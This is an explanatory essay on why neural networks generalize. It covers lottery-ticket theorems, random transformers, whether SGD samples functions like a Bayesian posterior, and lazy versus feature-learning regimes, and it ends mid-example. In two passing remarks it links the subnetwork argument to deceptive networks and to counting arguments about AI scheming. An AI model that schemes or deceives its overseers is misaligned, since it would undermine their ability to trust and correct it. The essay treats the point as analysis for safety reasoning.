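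In high dimensions, a neuron's random initial weights are unlikely to point close to a given target direction. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the target is typically about 0.1 in size. Among 1,000 random directions, the best has a cosine of about 0.32, or an angle of about 71 degrees. The chance that a random direction reaches a cosine of 0.9 is about 9 × 10⁻³⁸, so a network would need roughly 10³⁷ neurons to expect one match that close.

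Removing individual weights avoids this problem. Suppose a random neuron has 100 incoming weights, and we keep only those whose signs agree with the target's. If the weights and the target are both normally distributed, the neuron's cosine similarity to the target rises to about 0.45, which is higher than that of the best of 1,000 whole neurons. If we instead approximate each target weight by the sum of a subset of random weights, a few thousand random numbers are enough to get very close to the target.

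But no neuron in the random network pointed in that direction until the mask removed some of its inputs. Choosing the mask created new features, so finding a strong ticket counts as selecting existing parts only if the "parts" are individual random weights. The theorems therefore don't support the idea that the random network already contains useful features, and the result for whole neurons is evidence against it when there are many inputs.

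### Random transformers

Random weights can also produce useful behaviour without masks. Today's language models are transformers, in which an embedding turns each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) into a list of numbers. A series of layers processes these lists, using attention to pass information between positions in the text. An unembedding turns the result into a prediction.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings and unembedding of two-layer transformers and left the layers in between random. They compared these with fully trained transformers at two widths, where width is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. The table gives median accuracy over ten random starts.

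| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Looking up a value from earlier in the input | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

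The result on the parenthesis task is the most striking. The task has only four tokens, so when the position embeddings also stayed random, only 8,192 numbers were trained, and the random transformer still scored 100%. On the lookup task, the random layers showed a two-step attention pattern that also appears in fully trained transformers. One attention head linked each value to its marker, and a later head used the link to find the right value. The trained embeddings steer the network's activity into a few directions in which the random layers already perform the necessary computation, a process Zhong and Andreas call "subspace selection".

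This is stronger evidence for selection of parts than a mask is, because the layers that do the computing stay unchanged. But the embeddings contribute a good deal. On the remainder task, training arranged the number embeddings in circles, a structure that fully trained transformers also learn. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, which can only read out what the random layers compute, accuracy on new examples was 0.4%, no better than chance.

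Networks with random layers also did badly at storing facts. At width 128, they memorized 4.5% of a table of arbitrary associations, while fully trained networks memorized 80.5%. On simple children's stories, wide random transformers produced grammatical but mostly nonsensical text. At width 16, fully trained networks solved the remainder task almost perfectly while networks with random layers failed, so full training must have changed those layers in useful ways. A wide random network may contain a solution that full training never uses.

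Masks work on transformers too. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) made every layer of a translation model from the same random weights, with a different mask for each layer. On two translation datasets, the masked transformers reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained ones when they used an embedding from a trained model, and roughly 85% and 63% when the embedding was random.

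*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) later gave a proof for attention. Attention compares two positions by multiplying one position's list of numbers by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then taking the inner product of the results. The proof uses the fact that the target's two matrices act together as a single matrix. The random network's two matrices can then stand in for that matrix, just as two random layers stand in for one target layer. The paper proves that a random attention mechanism with H heads and input dimension d contains an approximation of any other attention mechanism with the same input dimension, if the hidden dimension of the random mechanism's heads is of order d·log(Hd^{3/2}). Heads in ordinary language models are usually much narrower than d, and so much narrower than the proof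 requires. The extension to whole transformers also leaves out normalization layers, which language models normally have.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make an untrained transformer, with random embeddings, attention and decoding, reconstruct a kernel estimator. A kernel estimator is a standard method that predicts by averaging known examples, giving the most similar ones the most weight. The information about the task here is all in the prompt.

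### Existence and ordinary training

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers every target network of a given size at once. The same random network contains one subnetwork that classifies digits correctly, another that gets every digit wrong, and a third that reproduces arbitrary labels. It also contains any deceptive network that is small enough, which matters for a later argument about scheming. All of these subnetworks exist before anyone chooses a task, so the presence of a good one can't explain why training arrives at good behaviour.

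The mask that picks out the good subnetwork has to hold a lot of information, which Pensia and colleagues proved by counting. A network with N weights has 2ᴺ masks, so masking can produce at most 2ᴺ functions. For masks to approximate every d × d matrix to within ε, N must be at least on the order of d²·log(1/ε). A mask therefore needs about as many bits as writing down the target's weights to that precision. The mask for Wide ResNet-50 can hold about 61 million bits, nearly five times as many as it would take to list the correct label of every ImageNet training image.

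Using a subnetwork also requires finding the right mask, and Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best one for every dataset. Training weights is just as hard in the worst case, and a search such as edge-popup can still succeed in practice. When Pensia and colleagues tested their construction, they first trained a digit-recognition network in the ordinary way. They then rebuilt its 397,000 weights from 3.7 million random numbers, which took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The rebuilt network matched the original's accuracy of 97.19%, but the method needed the trained weights as its target.

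The random network must also be larger than the target. Under the bound of Orseau and colleagues, the random network in the ten-layer example could have up to about 126,000 times as many weights as its target. The construction of Pensia and colleagues reduces the ratio to a logarithmic factor, but the random network is still larger and deeper than its target. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a random network contains solutions as good as the ones it can reach by training. In the ImageNet experiment, the masked Wide ResNet-50 matched a smaller trained network, but training the same Wide ResNet-50 normally gave 78.1% accuracy, almost five points higher.

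Ordinary SGD doesn't search for masks. It can change every weight by any amount, and can even flip its sign. Orseau and colleagues suggest that it may still effectively prune the network by driving unneeded weights towards zero. The first experiment by Zhou and colleagues offers a way to check this. If training did little except prune, a mask made from the trained network should recover most of the trained network's accuracy when applied to the starting weights. Their best masks of this kind reached 79.3% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% after training, and 24.0% for Conv-6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3%. A better way of deriving the mask might score higher, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is very large.

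Orseau and colleagues also offer a weaker version, in which pruning brings the network close to a good solution and gradient descent then adjusts the remaining weights. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this. They reset a trained network to its starting weights, but set to zero every weight that had moved towards zero during training. Pruned networks that started from these weights trained better than ordinary winning tickets. But the weights in a winning ticket move far during training, so gradient descent makes more than a minor final adjustment.

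## Does gradient descent pick functions as random sampling would?

The existence of good subnetworks alone can't explain why training so often ends with a good function. One possible explanation is that more weight settings produce good functions than bad ones. If most of the settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, a training method only has to find one that fits.

### The prior, the posterior and the optimizer

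The rule that takes each setting θ of the weights to the function it computes is the parameter-function map. Some functions have vastly more settings than others, and the prior P(f), the chance that random weights land on f, reflects this. Mingard and colleagues compare two distributions over the functions that fit a training set S:

- P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), the Bayesian posterior, which is what guess and check would produce.
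- P_SGD(f|S), the share of random starts from which SGD ends at f.

Take the single neuron from the first section, which fits its two training examples in a quarter of all directions, so that P(S) is 25%. Let f be the fitting function that also fires on the new input (1, 2). That takes a direction between 90 and 153.4 degrees, so P(f) is 17.6%, and

P_B(f|S) = 17.6 / 25 = 70%

The rule that turns a wrong neuron the shorter way round can serve as a model of SGD. A quarter of its runs start with a neuron that already fits, and 70% of those end up computing f. Of the other runs, 50% do. Overall, 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 55% of runs compute f, so the rule is a biased sampler.

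If gradient descent and random sampling produce the same distribution of functions in real networks, the architecture and initialization determine which functions training finds, and the optimizer contributes little beyond fitting the data. Any difference between the distributions would come from the optimizer's own bias.

### Why simple functions take up more room

If you fill a computer's memory with random bits and run them as a program, and the computer ignores any bits after the program ends, a given 10-bit program has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of coming up, and a given 100-bit program has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance. Something similar plausibly holds for neural networks, since a function that needs little information to specify leaves most of the weights free to vary.

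Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a bound from algorithmic information theory that has this form:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of description lowers the bound by a factor of 2ᵃ. The bound constrains the shape of any unevenness in the prior but doesn't prove that the prior is uneven, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured it.

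Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Among ten billion random networks, some functions appeared many times, whereas there would almost certainly be no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), which puts the top one near 1%. If that pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of 128 outputs. The pattern also appeared in a convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs, though they could sample only a small part of that network's function space.

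An uneven prior gives a guarantee about new data. Suppose there are m training examples and one draws functions from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, their average error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, if all labellings were equally likely, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would allow an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing. If P(S) were instead 10⁻³⁰⁰, the bound would fall to about 7%. A probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is far too small for drawing networks at random to work in practice, but it is large enough for the bound to guarantee good predictions.

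The guarantee applies to SGD only if SGD samples the weights that fit the training data roughly evenly, as Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed. It also helps only if the true function is simple. Their small network generalized poorly when they trained it on a complex function.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues later changed the prior by moving networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). This weakened the preference for simple functions, and generalization got worse, according to Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). That is better evidence than a correlation, although changing the initialization this way may also change how SGD behaves.

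### A million trained networks

The earlier paper by Mingard and colleagues tests the assumption about SGD. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They ran the training from a million random starts on the same 10,000 images, stopped each run as soon as the network got every training image right, and recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. Each pattern of 100 labels counts as one function, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰, fit the training images.

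They couldn't sample the posterior by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training labels, because random weights would practically never get 10,000 images right. Instead, they used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. As the hidden layers get wider, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. There is a formula for conditioning that distribution on the training labels, so they could draw test outputs without sampling any weights. They drew a million sets of test labels this way.

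The two samples matched closely. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample, and their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

Agreement within a factor of ten is close, given that the average fitting function has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Only about one pattern in 8 × 10²⁴ has three errors or fewer, and both methods nearly always picked such a pattern. Someone who only counted the fitting functions, as people count the possible goals of AI systems in some arguments, would have predicted about 50 errors.

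Mingard and colleagues found similar but often looser agreement for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothes, for a text-reading network trained on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Agreement tightened as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

All of these tasks had two classes, and the test sets had 50 or 100 examples. Larger test sets are infeasible because doubling the size roughly squares the number of networks to train, for example from a million to a trillion. The limit on training runs also means the experiments provide no direct evidence about functions that SGD reaches less than once in a million runs. The Gaussian process calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. With cross-entropy, the loss most people use for classification, it needed a further approximation and matched SGD less closely.

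The optimizer's settings also mattered. With cross-entropy and a variant of SGD called Adam, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair when explaining why networks' error is so far below 50%. But a more than twofold difference in error is large for someone choosing between two trained networks.

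### Why SGD might behave like a sampler

SGD follows slopes, so it isn't obvious that it should land on functions in proportion to their volume in weight space. Mingard and colleagues offer a rough argument for why it might. The posterior probability of a function f measures how much of the weight space computes f. The probability that SGD reaches f measures the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to f. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, its basin is probably larger too, whatever the details of the slopes. If the volumes differ only by a factor of three, those details could easily determine which basin is larger. Mingard and colleagues compare this to evolution, which tends to find common structures long before it has explored all the alternatives.

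The argument predicts that agreement will break down when the posterior is flatter, and it did when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training digits random labels. The average test error was 5.8% under the Gaussian process and 13.4% under SGD. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD still found the functions that were common under the posterior, along with many that were rare.

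Another argument that gradient descent resembles random sampling comes from its noise. Each SGD step uses a small batch, so it follows the true slope downhill with some random error. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which this amounts to sampling from a version of the posterior: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that varies slowly across the weight space. However, the result describes where SGD settles in the long run, and Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training at the first perfect fit. They themselves warn that the time needed may be prohibitive.

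Reducing the noise doesn't remove the problem. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that running noiseless training forever can give a different result from letting noisy training settle and then reducing the noise towards zero. This is because a noiseless run can stay in the region where it started, while a run with even slight noise eventually visits every region.

### Guess and check with real networks

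In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) dropped the infinite-width approximation and trained finite networks without gradients, in one case by drawing uniformly random weights until a network fit the training data. With few training examples, test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. They also deliberately trained small networks to fit 11 examples but fail on five test examples, which showed that bad solutions exist even though ordinary training seldom produces them. They proposed that networks generalize mainly because solutions that generalize well fill most of the weight space that fits the data, an idea that became known as the volume hypothesis.

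Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, much larger than usual. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network labels every training example correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes and SGD stops improving.

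Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network rescales the outputs without changing which is larger. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly, test accuracy rose in almost every case.

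So SGD has a helpful bias of its own in this experiment, with an error of about 4% compared with 17% for guess and check. But guess and check still did far better than the 50% expected by chance, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the generalization here.

Their experiments used at most 32 training images, because the number of tries guess and check needs rises exponentially with the number of images. Random coin flips would match 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion tries. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images and saw agreement improve with more data, so the two results may not conflict.

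The two groups also sampled under different conditions. For the closest match with SGD, Mingard and colleagues treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and conditioned on outputs near those values. Guess and check accepts any output on the correct side of zero, however close to zero it is. Peleg and Hein found that SGD reaches networks with wider margins than guess and check does, so an input has to change more before its label flips. Conditioning on outputs near −1 and 1 placed a similar requirement on the Gaussian process samples, which may explain some of their agreement with SGD.

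### Width and depth

If a change of architecture affects SGD and guess-and-check in the same way, the architecture is probably responsible. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same. It also didn't change the chance that a random network would fit the data. They credit the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse and left SGD the same or worse, and they attribute this to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

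Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved nearly the opposite about depth in matrix factorization, a simpler setting where the network is a product of several matrices. The task is to recover a low-rank table of numbers, one whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from partial measurements. Under guess and check, generalization gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as more matrices are multiplied together.

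The rough reason is that each entry of a wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries are close to independent normal numbers, and the measured entries carry essentially no information about the others. In a deep product, small differences in stretching build up. If each factor stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as the next, twenty factors stretch it about 3,300 times as much, and the product has nearly rank one. Random products therefore tend to have the simple structure that helps on this task when they are deep but not when they are wide. Gradient descent can do well in the wide case, so the volume hypothesis provably fails there.

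### Sampling with more data

Pakman and colleagues ask whether dataset size could explain the conflict. They contrast Peleg and Hein with Yang and colleagues (2026), who used simulation methods from physics on larger datasets. In many of the cases Yang's group studied, typical networks that fit the training data did at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

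To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights then has 2ᴺ possible settings, and g(A, Q) is the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. They estimated g(A, Q) with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings.

1. Start with the same guess for every g(A, Q).
2. Flip a few weights, here usually three to nine, and work out the new pair (A′, Q′).
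3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), so that the walk moves readily towards pairs that seem rare.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor greater than 1, which discourages the walk from coming back.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

The walk can reach networks that fit the training data perfectly but that plain guess and check would never find. Random sampling among these networks would almost always give the test accuracy shared by the most parameter settings. The largest run took 645 hours.

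Pakman and colleagues used small convolutional networks to sort images of digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes. The base network had about 76,000 weights, the deeper one slightly more and the wider one about 152,000. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of randomly sampled networks with no training errors, alongside the average accuracy from gradient training. Gradient descent used the whole training set at every step, and SGD used batches.

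| Data and network | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 30 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| | 300 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| | 600 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| | 300 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| | 600 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
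| Fashion-MNIST, base | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 30 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| | 300 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| | 600 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 30 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| | 300 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| | 600 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient training was ahead by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 with 600. All twelve gaps were smaller at 600 images than at 30, though four grew between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

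That conclusion depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, and such a gap tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of their error rates rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. The gap might not close with a full-sized dataset, and networks with ordinary weights might behave differently, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

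Random sampling also did slightly better in their wider networks in five of six comparisons. Greater width has therefore made guess and check worse in a theorem, made no difference in one set of experiments and helped in another, so any general rule about width seems unlikely to hold.

### The volume around a language model

Nobody can run guess and check on a language model, but we can try to estimate how unlikely it would be to succeed. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes noticeably. The region within that limit is a neighbourhood, and its local volume is the probability that a random initialization would land in it.

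The method picks a random direction in weight space and finds the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed too much. In n dimensions, volume grows as rⁿ, so the method estimates volume by averaging rⁿ over many directions. With millions of dimensions, a direction in which r is 1% longer adds vastly more to the average than the rest, and a random sample almost always misses the longest ones. The plain estimate is therefore millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling flat directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already keeps about each weight. They still don't know how close their estimates are to the true value, and the estimates are probably still too low.

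For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, they drew the boundary at an average difference of 0.01 nats between the two networks' predictions, which is a very close match. They estimate the chance of landing there at

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

or one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

This doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, because any specific region in 31 million dimensions is tiny. Even getting just the sign of every weight right by chance has a probability of 2^(−31 million), or about one in 10^(9.3 million). The hypothesis is about the relative volumes of solutions that fit the data. Suppose a good solution has a volume of 10^(−360 million), and a bad one that fits the data equally well has 10^(−361 million). A fair sampler would choose the good one 10^(1 million) times as often. Dividing by P(S) removes the absolute size. Similarly, 10⁻³⁰⁰ was large enough for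 a useful guarantee earlier.

The number does rule out guess and check as a way of training such a model from scratch. Gradients are indispensable for finding a solution, whatever decides which solution they find. (Random search close to weights that are already trained is a much easier problem.)

The estimate also doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because it describes one trained network and doesn't measure how often SGD reaches that network compared with the alternatives. A better test compares two networks that both fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training data. By the end of training, the poisoned network generalized worse and had the smaller local volume, as the hypothesis predicts. The plain and improved estimation methods agreed on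 which volume was smaller, which is reassuring because these estimates can have large errors.

Scherlis and Belrose think that the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. In a bowl-shaped valley, gradient descent approaches the bottom much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so the weights don't spread out as the posterior would. They prefer a weaker "basin" version, in which the final weights can follow the wrong distribution within a basin, but training should end up in each low-loss basin roughly in proportion to its volume under the prior. That would be enough for generalization if the networks in a basin behave alike. They leave to future work the task of measuring the set of starting weights that leads to a given behaviour, which would show how likely SGD is to produce that behaviour,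 for comparison with random sampling.

### Sampled networks can have learned features

Even perfect agreement between SGD and random sampling would not show whether training selects existing subnetworks or builds new ones. The posterior covers all the weight settings that fit the training data, and the hidden features in those settings may be very different from those of a typical random network.

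In the one-neuron example, guess and check accepts only directions between 90 and 180 degrees. Conditioning on the data changes which features are typical, even though no weight moves. This effect vanishes in the infinitely wide networks behind the Gaussian process, because so many neurons contribute to fitting the data that none has to differ noticeably from a random one. The closest match between SGD and the posterior therefore comes from a calculation in which the posterior has no learned features, even if the trained networks had some.

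Finite networks can be different. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* uses gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. Once this process settles, it samples from a Bayesian posterior in which each weight's prior variance is the noise temperature divided by the strength of the decay. In this model, neurons that start slightly better aligned with a task become more aligned, so the posterior includes neurons shaped by the task. *Phase Transitions in Attention* also uses a Bayesian posterior to explain how a transformer acquires a copy head, an attention head that copies information from elsewhere in the input. Drawing whole networks at random until one fits can thus yield a network full of features suited to the task, even if the first network drawn had none.

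## How far do a network's features move during training?

We need to track the weights to see how much a network's hidden features change, because comparing functions can't show this. In lazy training, the random starting weights determine a fixed set of functions, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes.

### A linear approximation to the network

If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the output on an input x changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights:

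f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the rate at which the output on x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though usually not in x. The functions it can produce as θ varies make up the network's tangent space at initialization.

Now take one gradient step with step size η, on a loss of half the squared error summed over the training examples. The step moves the weights by −η times the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ). Putting this into the approximation gives the change in the output on any input x:

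Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another.

We can check this on the three-neuron network from the first section. With all its weights trainable, its starting kernel is 1.64 for the input (1, 0) with itself, 2.00 for (0, 1) with itself, and 0.48 between the two. For a step of size 0.1 on both examples together, the formula predicts outputs of 0.688 and 0.642. The actual outputs after the step are 0.691 and 0.640.

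After the step, the weights have moved, so the kernel is slightly different. In lazy training, this difference stays negligible from beginning to end. The network then enters the calculation only through its frozen kernel and its starting output, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The final result has an exact formula, which St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, credit to Arthur Jacot and colleagues (2018):

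f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·(y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the starting function, X is the list of training inputs and y the list of their targets. For the three-neuron network, a frozen kernel would give an output of 0.84 on the new input (1, 1). Training the output weights alone gave 0.25, and training the hidden weights alone gave 1.

### Why width can make training lazy

Suppose a two-layer network has h hidden neurons and multiplies their summed contributions by 1/√h. Training has to change the output by about 1. If every neuron changes its contribution by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by

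h × (1/√h) × δ = √h·δ

so δ only has to be about 1/√h. With 10,000 neurons, each needs to change by about 0.01. The kernel is an average over neurons, and if no neuron changes much, neither does the average. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide under this scaling, the kernel approaches a fixed function that no longer depends on the random draw of weights and doesn't move during training.

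With a factor of 1/h instead of 1/√h, the same sum gives h × (1/h) × δ = δ, so each neuron has to change by about 1 however wide the network is. Under this mean-field scaling, features keep moving even in the infinite-width limit, so width alone doesn't make a network lazy.

The scale of the output matters in the same way. Chizat and colleagues showed how to make a network lazy at any width. Subtract the starting output and multiply the rest by a number α:

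F(x) = α·(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀))

Changing F by 1 only requires changing f by 1/α. At α = 100, the weights move about a hundredth as far as at α = 1, and the linear approximation holds well.

For deeper networks, Yang and Hu (2021) developed μP, a way of setting each layer's initialization scale and learning rate so that hidden features still change during training even as the width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe one of Yang and Hu's tests, in which networks learned word representations and then had to complete analogies. The infinitely wide lazy network scored close to zero because its word representations stayed random, while the μP network did much better. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) identifies initialization scale, learning rate and width as the three quantities that together determine which regime a very wide network is in.

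### Measuring the change

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied α over eleven orders of magnitude. They trained networks with three hidden layers to sort pictures of clothes into two groups, using 10,000 training images and up to 20 random starts for each setting. Networks of different widths switched regime at the same value of √h·α, where h is the width, so the boundary value of α falls as 1/√h. When √h·α was about 1,000 or more, test error matched that of a network whose kernel they had frozen at initialization. At α = 1, reaching that threshold takes a width of about a million. Below the boundary, the change in the kernel grew by up to a hundredfold for each tenfold decrease in √h·α.

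Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, where features barely move, but convolutional networks did better on CIFAR-10 when their features moved. Good test accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned features.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights with α = 1, which is ordinary training, and with α = 100. They measured how closely the kernel still matched its starting value, how closely the last hidden layer's grouping of the images matched its original grouping, and what share of ReLU neurons were still on or off for the same inputs. At α = 100, all three measures stayed close to a perfect match. At α = 1, all three fell steadily and a large share of the neurons switched, so ordinary training of this network is not lazy.

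The two regimes also differed in how they learned from data with bad labels. George and colleagues gave 15% of the training images random labels. The ordinary network learned the correctly labelled images first and barely fit the others for much of the run, while the lazy network soon began to learn both together. The ordinary network also reached a lower test loss.

The kernel can change a lot early in training and then settle. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Fort and colleagues (2020) in which the kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs (passes through the data). Its rate of change then dropped quickly, after which training was approximately linear. A network can thus behave like a linear model for most of its training, but the functions in that model come from weights that have already learned from the data.

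Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found an extreme case. They trained a two-layer network from small weights to tell 0s from 1s, using images they had "whitened", or rescaled so that the data varied equally in every direction. The kernel turned towards the task by about time 50, but the loss and the kernel's overall size only began to change at about time 300. From then on, the kernel grew but barely turned, so measurements that started when the loss began to fall would have missed nearly all of the feature learning. The frozen-kernel formula predicted the trained network well with the final kernel and badly with the initial one. The effect was weaker on images that had not been whitened, where the kernel kept turning while the loss fell.

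In grokking, a network's accuracy on new data jumps long after it has fitted its training data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the hidden features were already changing before the jump.

A common measure of kernel change is one minus the cosine similarity of the two kernels, with each kernel treated as a list of numbers. This distance can be small on a few inputs even when a neuron has changed a lot. Training turned neuron A of the three-neuron network through 53 degrees, but the kernel distance on the two training inputs was only about 0.08.

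### Transformers and language models

That caution applies to *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), which tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points over 800 epochs. The kernel changed rapidly for about 50 epochs and looked constant from epoch 219. This agrees with what Fort and colleagues found in older architectures, though ten points is a small sample.

Most measurements on language models have been made during fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but its directions remained stable. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared two kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights. The model's kernel, measured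 on 256 samples, hardly moved under reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but moved more under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

In both studies, the "initial" kernel is that of a pretrained model, so lazy fine-tuning is compatible with any amount of feature building during pretraining. These results are therefore not evidence that language models stay close to their random starting weights.

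### A target that fixed features can't fit

The measurements show only that features often move, but for some targets one can prove that they have to. Malach and colleagues cited one such result, a limit on how well random features can approximate a single ReLU neuron. The following example has an easier proof, which also covers lazy networks.

Take 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a secret set S containing 49 of them. The target is

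y = (1/7)·(sum of the inputs in S) + (product of the inputs in S)

The product, or parity, is 1 when an even number of the inputs in S are −1, and −1 otherwise. The two terms are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1.

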